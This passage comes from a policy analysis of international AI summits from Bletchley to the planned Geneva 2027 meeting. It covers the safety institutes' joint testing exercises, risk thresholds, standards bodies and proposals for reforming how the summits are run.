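The workshop compared two proposals. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios step by step. The other sets thresholds using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. The choice can greatly change the estimated risk. For example, if an average attacker has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of an attack's three stages, and the stages are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. But attackers who complete the first stage are probably more skilled than average.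 If their chance at each later stage is 50 per cent, the attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time. A regulator with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the model based on the first calculation but stop it based on the second.

Bayesian networks can represent such dependence, and assessors can update them as new evidence comes in. However, the networks need many probabilities that nobody has measured and that experts often estimate badly. Jackson and colleagues present their list of open questions as a research agenda. A committee could write down one of the proposed methods now, but it would have little evidence that the method gives the right answer.

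### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The most substantial technical follow-up to Seoul came from the AI safety institutes. Ministers in Seoul planned for the institutes to share datasets and work together on testing guidelines, and a separate statement of intent had already set out the aim of cooperation. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its mission statement (2024) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States would be the network's first chair and that the network would work on synthetic content, testing and risk assessment.

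Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had already tried a joint test on one model. They ran it on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, to see how well different sets of tools could work together. The first lesson in their report is that "small methodological differences can have a large impact" on the results, so institutes that thought they were running the same test could get different scores.

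For example, suppose a model solves a type of problem 30 per cent of the time. One institute gives it one attempt at each problem and records a success rate of 30 per cent. Another gives it five attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, the second institute records 83 per cent. Both call their figure a success rate, but if the pass mark were 50 per cent, they would reach opposite verdicts.

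To address the problem, the institutes first documented how each had run the test so that they could discuss the effect of the differences, and they debugged their code together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on NIST's website. Singapore and Britain had each invested in a platform. The network ran the model on both, which let it compare the platforms without making either country give up its own.

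In the next exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, the institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's account, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), is dated 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The exercise followed up the Seoul statement, in which ministers had asked for testing methods that take account of linguistic and cultural diversity. By the Paris summit, the institutes had therefore responded to Seoul with a better way to test models, but not with a threshold.

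A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

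The agents often failed, and AISI, the British institute, reports a pass rate of about 40 per cent in English. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. In an earlier exercise based on conversations, the highest pass rates were about 99 per cent. Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but for some models and risks they were no stronger than in other languages, or were weaker.

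AISI thinks the results may suggest that agents are much less safe than chatbots, but it warns that the exercises used different models and topics and that the datasets were limited. A standard would make the comparison easier by keeping the test design fixed.

The institutes also examined the quality of "judge" models, which grade the answers of other AI systems. These save a lot of human labour but can introduce errors. Suppose a model behaves safely in 40 per cent of tasks, and the judge passes every safe response but also one in five unsafe ones. The reported pass rate will be 52 per cent. Another institute with a stricter judge could report 40 per cent for the same responses, so a test standard has to cover the judge as well as the questions.

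In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the change reflected a "re-focus" on testing methods. Britain became coordinator at the same time, after a meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Like the British and American institutes, the network dropped "safety" from its name, but the new name also describes its work more accurately, since the joint tests had mainly been about measurement methods.

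The network's members later met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces it. Such general guidance is a useful step towards a standard, but members can all follow it and still choose different judges, pass marks and numbers of attempts.

### The G7, the standards bodies and China

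ISO, IEC and the ITU held an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025. These organisations are much closer to the drafting of standards than ministers are, and meeting can help them avoid duplicating one another's work. But their leaders can't declare a standard at a summit either. At ISO and IEC, experts would still have to draft it and national bodies would still have to vote on it.

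The G7 has concentrated on reporting. Its Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023, now has a framework for companies to report how they manage AI risks. The G7 updated the framework around a meeting of digital ministers in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the new version includes additional sources of data and that there are efforts to encourage use of the OECD's classification of AI incidents. A common classification could be very useful, because two countries can't compare their numbers of incidents if one counts every harmful answer by a chatbot and the other counts only injuries. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions for this reason.

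The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their meeting in Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, but none of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce attended, and some joined the leaders for lunch to discuss regulation and infrastructure. The G7 also had an offer on AI standards to consider. In an article that Tanner and colleagues list, Tom Wheeler urged it to accept the offer "but make it enforceable". Companies could help a lot with drafting the standards, but there is good reason to have outsiders set the pass mark, because companies would want tests that their own models can pass.

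In July, the ITU held a workshop on testing at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, building on benchmark work by one of its study groups. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. China is outside the institutes' network, so it has good reason to start its own. The Chinese initiative could fill a gap if the two groups exchange methods. Otherwise, developers may face two sets of tests that produce different results for the same model.

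Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which experts thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The experts generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the government institutes. Several wanted these evaluators to assess models continuously, because a model's behaviour can change after release. A certificate from a single test could therefore go out of date, so a standard would have to specify when to repeat the test.

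### What summits can add to standards work

Summits can help standards work by giving it political backing, deadlines and common terms. The institutes might have compared their tests without a summit, but the Seoul meeting gave ten members a public reason to do it together, and the network opened six months after their statement of intent. The results on languages were ready for the next summit. The ministers also gave specialists something definite to work on by naming two examples of severe risk. The summit brought 27 governments into the discussion of intolerable risk thresholds for AI. Jackson and colleagues trace efforts to set such thresholds back to Seoul, but Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in 2023.

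The European experience shows that a deadline alone does little. CEN and CENELEC had a formal request and a law that depended on their work, yet they missed both deadlines for finishing it. The ministers at Seoul made nobody responsible for drafting the thresholds, so their deadline was even weaker. NIH had turned the conclusions of Asilomar into detailed rules in sixteen months, but it was a single agency with its own committee and could decide when the rules were good enough.

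Political backing can also fade before the technical work is finished. The United States chaired the institutes' network in 2024. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing and gives NIST, which houses the American institute, only a consultative role. If a standards project loses support, ISO and IEC rules require someone to cancel it. No such rule covers summit promises, so governments can drop them without announcing that they have failed.

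Governments could make better use of existing procedures. ISO and IEC can publish a document from an outside organisation as a Publicly Available Specification when there is an urgent market need. The committee's chair can start the eight-week ballot, which requires a simple majority of the participating members that vote. The next summit could ask the institutes' network to write one narrow test, such as one for whether an agent leaks confidential data, and to submit it by a set date. If ISO and IEC later turned it into a full standard, the time laboratories spent comparing results would not count towards the 36-month limit. Governments would still have to choose the pass mark and decide what happens to a model that fails.

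## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All eight meetings produced a published text, but only a few led anyone to act differently. The last column of the table lists what changed afterwards, whether or not the meeting caused it.

| Case | Participants | Agreement sought | Most specific promise | Deadline | Body charged with follow-up | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
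| National Academies workshop, 2023 | 26 speakers, mostly American | None; an exchange of views | None | None | None | Published proceedings |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries, the EU, companies, researchers | Facts and principles; access to models for testing | Companies will support outside testing of their next models | None, except to meet again in 2024 | None | Two safety institutes; partial access to models |
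| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | Actions by companies; shared risk thresholds | Each company will publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | None | 12 of 20 companies had published by March 2025; no shared thresholds |
| International AI Safety Report, 2024–26 | About 100 experts; advisers from some 30 countries | Facts | A new edition before each summit | Each summit | Secretariat in the British institute | Three editions; little sign of changed decisions |
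| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU, the African Union Commission | Principles and new institutions | Support for observatories on AI and jobs | None | None for the statement as a whole | A public interest AI platform; an energy observatory |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, two organisations | Principles on access to AI | Companies will publish statistics on how people use AI | None | None | None clearly due to the summit so far |
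| Singapore Consensus, 2025–26 | Over 100 participants each time | Topics for research | None | None | Secretariat for the next edition | A shared agenda; a Singaporean scheme to accredit testers |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2026 | 40 experts; 163 countries in Geneva | Facts; shared priorities | An annual scientific report | Next session, May 2027 | General Assembly | A first report and a first session |

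The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus each have a secretariat to produce the next edition, but no official body checks whether governments and companies keep the promises they make at summits. After the Seoul summit, a few nonprofits checked on their own initiative.

### Four explanations

Some meetings may have led to action because few people negotiated, the promise had a date, someone could put the result into effect, or the parties gained by matching one another. A meeting counts here as leading to action if someone did something they would probably have done later, or not at all, without the meeting.

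The Seoul summit most clearly changed what happened afterwards, because its deadline seems to have brought several safety frameworks forward. Bletchley's effect is less clear, and the evidence for it is mainly the timing of the two safety institutes and the commissioning of the scientific report. The workshop had no clear effect. Paris helped launch two institutions, but their backers might have founded them anyway. It is still early to judge New Delhi and the UN.

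A small group probably finds it easier to agree on something specific, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. At Bletchley, ten governments, the EU and ten companies produced the testing statement, while all 28 countries together agreed on little more than a description of the danger. Only sixteen companies made the original Seoul commitments, whereas 90 countries endorsed a New Delhi text with hardly any commitments in it. But many small meetings lead to no action. The workshop had 26 speakers, and the Beijing red lines of 2024 also came from a small group of scientists, yet nobody seems to have adopted them as they stand. Asilomar was about as large as Bletchley, and binding rules followed. Hosts also tend to keep a meeting small when they already have a definite purpose for it, so the purpose may matter more than the size.

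Two undertakings made in Seoul had the same deadline, so they can be compared directly. Most of the companies published the safety frameworks they had promised, but the shared risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose did not appear. Setting a date was not enough, because the governments had to agree with one another on a measurement that nobody yet knew how to make, whereas each company could write its framework without anyone else's consent. A similar difference probably explains why the Safety Report, whose chair can settle the wording alone, has met every summit deadline, while the European standards bodies missed two in a row.

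Velasco and colleagues call the regular schedule of summits "essential" for turning early discussions into firm commitments. They wrote this in January 2025, a month before the Seoul deadline, so they could credit the schedule with the companies' promise, but it was too early to know how many companies would keep it.

Asilomar is the best evidence that a meeting needs a body able to adopt its result, since an NIH committee met the next day and applied the scientists' rules. Bletchley also fits this pattern, because the British government could make its own taskforce permanent. The workshop and New Delhi fit too, since nobody had the job of adopting their results and little followed. The Seoul companies fit if each company counts as the body that adopts its own promise.

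This explanation can fit almost any result. The ministers at Seoul represented governments that could have written thresholds into law but didn't. If we say they were not really able to, because they lacked a method or political will, then "able" comes close to meaning "did it in the end". A fairer test would be to name the responsible body before a meeting and see afterwards what it did.

The joint testing and the pledges to pause have both turned out as the theory predicts. In the format game, two regulators both prefer a shared test format to separate ones. The safety institutes were in roughly that position when they began comparing their tests, and they have continued through three joint exercises and a change of name. In the release game, each developer gains by breaking a promise to wait, and four leading companies have since weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

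The distinction explains other cases less well. The automated laboratories discussed at the workshop also needed a common format, but nothing in the proceedings suggests that the meeting led to one. In New Delhi, companies agreed to improve tests in neglected languages. Common methods would help everyone there, but each company remained free to choose its own. Several developers have let governments test unreleased models, which takes time, requires giving up some secrecy, and has little to do with matching. The distinction seems more useful for predicting whether a promise will last than whether a meeting will produce one.

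Eight cases can't settle whether any of the four explanations is right. If each explanation is a yes-or-no question, there are sixteen combinations of answers, so at least half have no case. The cases also depend on one another, since governments commissioned the Safety Report at Bletchley and the deadline set at Seoul was the Paris summit. And a bad explanation could look good by chance. Suppose all four are worthless and each has a one-half probability of fitting any given case. Each would then have about a 14 per cent chance of fitting at least six of the eight cases, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 46 per cent.

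The comparison within Seoul deserves more weight than the comparisons between cases, because the host, the week and the deadline were the same. It suggests that a promise is most likely to be kept when one party can keep it alone and outsiders can see whether it has. But this idea comes from these same results, so it needs testing on a new case.

### The same experts in different reports

The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the UN panel's report all conclude that present methods of testing AI models are inadequate. These conclusions are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee. The texts also share evidence, because the Singapore committee used the Safety Report for its first draft and the UN panel's report often cites it.

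Bengio is the most prominent example but not the only one. Hiroaki Kitano and Vukosi Marivate both spoke at the National Academies workshop. Kitano later became an adviser to the Safety Report, and Marivate later joined the UN panel. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University sits on the Singapore committee and, like Bengio, co-wrote the Oxford memo on the future of the summits.

Because of the overlap, agreement among the reports could be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports. If a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a panel judges such claims correctly four times out of five, then one panel's endorsement raises the odds in the claim's favour to 4 to 1. Endorsements from three independent panels raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). But if two of the panels copied the third, the odds are still 4 to 1. The real reports fall somewhere between these two cases,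 and nobody knows where.

The overlap in contributors doesn't make the reports wrong. The number of people with the right expertise is limited, and the Safety Report's contributors included critics of predictions of catastrophe. Bengio's involvement hasn't made the texts uniform either, since the Singapore text sounds much more urgent about biological attacks than the UN panel's does.

Agreement is more persuasive when it comes from people with different interests. The developers that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 did not find their models harmless, even though they had a commercial reason to. That is better corroboration than another report from some of the same people.

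### The Oxford proposals

People who study the summits have spent a good deal of effort on how to organise them better. The most detailed plan is the Oxford memo by Velasco and colleagues. It isn't a disinterested one. Besides Bengio and the past organisers who contributed, two of the authors worked for Google DeepMind, and the plan would give leading AI companies a place in the most important talks. (The authors add that not all of them agree with every recommendation.)

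Velasco and colleagues worried that the series depended too much on each host, which had to invite the participants, choose the subject and find the staff, usually in a hurry. They also thought that later hosts might know less about advanced AI than Britain and South Korea did. Their July 2026 follow-up, *One Year Later*, concluded that the series still had informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

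| Proposal, January 2025 | How it would work | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | A core group of leading AI countries and companies works on governing advanced AI; a wider group discusses how AI can serve the public | Not adopted; the 2026 review asks for it again |
| Lasting secretariat | A small team stays on from one summit to the next, and each host adds its own staff | Not adopted |
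| Three hosts working together | The previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda over several years | Hosts known up to 2028, but each still sets its own agenda |
| Interim technical meetings | Ministers and specialists meet between summits to discuss new science and check progress on earlier promises | Still a proposal; the safety institutes meet separately |

Countries have made progress on choosing hosts two years ahead, as Velasco and colleagues wanted. According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), the Swiss president announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host in 2027 and looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could therefore already plan together.

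Velasco and colleagues did not want a large bureaucracy. They accepted that a head of government puts more effort into a summit that also serves national interests, and that negotiators can use the summit's prominence to get promises from other participants. They therefore proposed that hosts keep the final say over the results of their own summits.

This concession limits what the reform could have achieved. A permanent team could have brought to Paris a list of the companies that had promised a safety framework but not yet produced one. But France could have left the list out of its statement, and India could still have published a declaration without the word "safety". A secretariat would be more useful for preserving the record than for restraining a host. It would still be worth having, because a government can currently drop an old promise just by not mentioning it.

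Velasco and colleagues also recommended annual summits, but the interval between summits has grown every time, from six and a half months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. Long gaps weaken the argument that regular meetings hold participants to their promises, because a company can revise its promises several times before governments next meet to discuss them, as Anthropic has done with its safety policy. Interim meetings would address this better than another large summit, which takes a host a year or more to prepare.

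### Attending without influence

Velasco and colleagues want the most consequential talks to take place in a small group. Their critics think this already happens. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but largely leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

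Alanoca and Okolo trace the paradox through the series. Few civil society groups were at Bletchley. France gave outsiders places on a steering committee and in working groups, with mixed results, but restricted access to the main summit. India opened its summit to the public and included civil society sessions in the official programme, but excluded civil society on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Alanoca and Okolo add that the dates clashed with the start of Ramadan and with Chinese New Year. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, criticised the exclusion at the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

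The dates of the drafts support the critics even more than the closed sessions do. Negotiators had almost finished the New Delhi text by 10 February, six days before the summit opened, so hardly anyone who attended could have changed it, even in the closed sessions. A campaign group that wanted to influence the wording needed to see a draft in January. Governments that endorsed the declaration only after the summit had no better chance of changing it.

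Poorer countries also gained little from a summit that India had designed around their concerns. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* points out that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives. Organiser, a weekly that broadly supports the Indian government, reports in *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) that all 90 countries took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, but only 22 signed it.

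Both sides of the design debate want a coordinating body, an agenda that covers several years, a clear way to choose hosts and some way to monitor promises. They disagree mainly about the core group. Hickok and colleagues call for "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. Velasco and colleagues would separate the tracks, concentrate political declarations in the core track, and admit companies to that track, perhaps as observers. They want civil society to contribute, but do not offer it a comparable place in the core track.

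The provisional list for the core group has 15 countries and the European Union. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, 75 would be in the wider group, which would discuss the benefits of AI while the core group settled the rules.

There is a serious argument for this, because rules on the most capable models will mainly restrain a few developers in a few countries, and an agreement without them would achieve little. The Seoul commitments worked as well as they did because the companies that signed could carry them out. Outside groups that had not taken part in the talks then did very useful work by counting which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised.

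But METR could make its count only because the text named a document and a date. The companies had little reason to want such details. An outsider with no commercial interest had good reason to ask for them, because people who expect to monitor a promise are likely to notice when its wording makes it impossible to check.

Summits could address much of both arguments by handling comments the way standards committees do. A core group of governments and companies could publish a draft of the summit text two or three months ahead and answer every comment on it. Critics would know why the drafters had rejected a suggestion, and nobody would gain a veto. Hickok and colleagues ask for something close to this, a standard process for collecting and using contributions from outside government and industry. They also have an interest in such a system, since their organisations ran a side event in New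 Delhi and would have more influence under it.

### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Oxford proposals might have ruled Switzerland out as host, because only core members could bid and Switzerland is not on the provisional list. But Velasco and colleagues also wanted neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend, and Switzerland meets that aim better than most of the countries they named.

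The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government hopes for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. Albert Rösti's ministry leads the preparations, and the government's delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, coordinates them. She is a former director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN depends on steady contributions from more than twenty states, so she has experience of keeping governments committed to a project for longer than one meeting.

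The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, roughly a fifth of what Britain's technology department spent on Bletchley. Sponsors may contribute, but the government says their money will not affect the agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes the budget as rather small. A small budget need not prevent a good result, because getting a specific promise from companies requires little from the host except negotiating time.

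Rösti's view of the summit's purpose may be a bigger obstacle. Netzwoche reports that he said the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. In May 2026, the Swiss communications office had noted that the Paris summit also served to present France as a centre of innovation (BAKOM, 2026). Rösti has said that he favours international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

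Parliament has been pushing for more. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that members of every parliamentary group want the summit to focus on global risks. Linda de Ventura and 14 other members went further with a motion for Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement to control severe risks from the most capable AI. The government shares part of their concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). It supports a separate cross-party motion for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it, reports Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs that motion, in *Parldigi direkt* (2026). Andrey thinks the government has become bolder after hesitating at first.

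Andrey wants international rules for extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing. One of his models is Basel, where banking supervisors have negotiated rules for more than fifty years. The comparison is useful because the Basel Committee has a limited membership of authorities that supervise banks, which can adopt its rules at home and agree to do so by set dates. The rules have no legal force of their own. Until 2009 almost all the members were from rich countries, so a copy of the committee for AI would invite the same complaint as the Oxford core group.

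Andrey also suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent tester of AI. That would give the summit one body able to act on its results, though other countries would have to trust the tests. The standards organisations ISO, IEC and ITU are all based in Geneva, so it would be easier to bring them a draft test.

The Swiss have made some promising statements about participation. In July, speaking for some forty countries, Rösti called for genuinely multistakeholder processes and said that including developing countries would be one of Switzerland's themes in 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider wants to help communities with fewer resources find their way through the many bodies that deal with AI, and expects partners in Geneva to help with this (Schneider, *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

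Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and prices will keep many people away from Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. Most governments already have diplomats there, so the cost will fall mainly on researchers and civil society groups. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* reports that the initiative and an Indian partner brought close to 50 such participants from poorer countries to the New Delhi meeting. If Switzerland paid 4,000 francs each for 200 people, it would spend 800,000 francs, or 13 per cent of the estimated budget. That would allow more of them to attend, but they would have more influence if the organisers also sent them a draft in the spring.

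Contributors to a consultation summarised in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) want practical tools that remain useful after the summit. The Swiss government's published aims do not yet include anything that specific, or a document that companies or governments must produce by June. The organisers still have time to ask for such a document. In early December 2026 the summit was six and a half months away. Britain and South Korea had about as long between the Bletchley summit and the Seoul summit, where they announced the companies' commitments.
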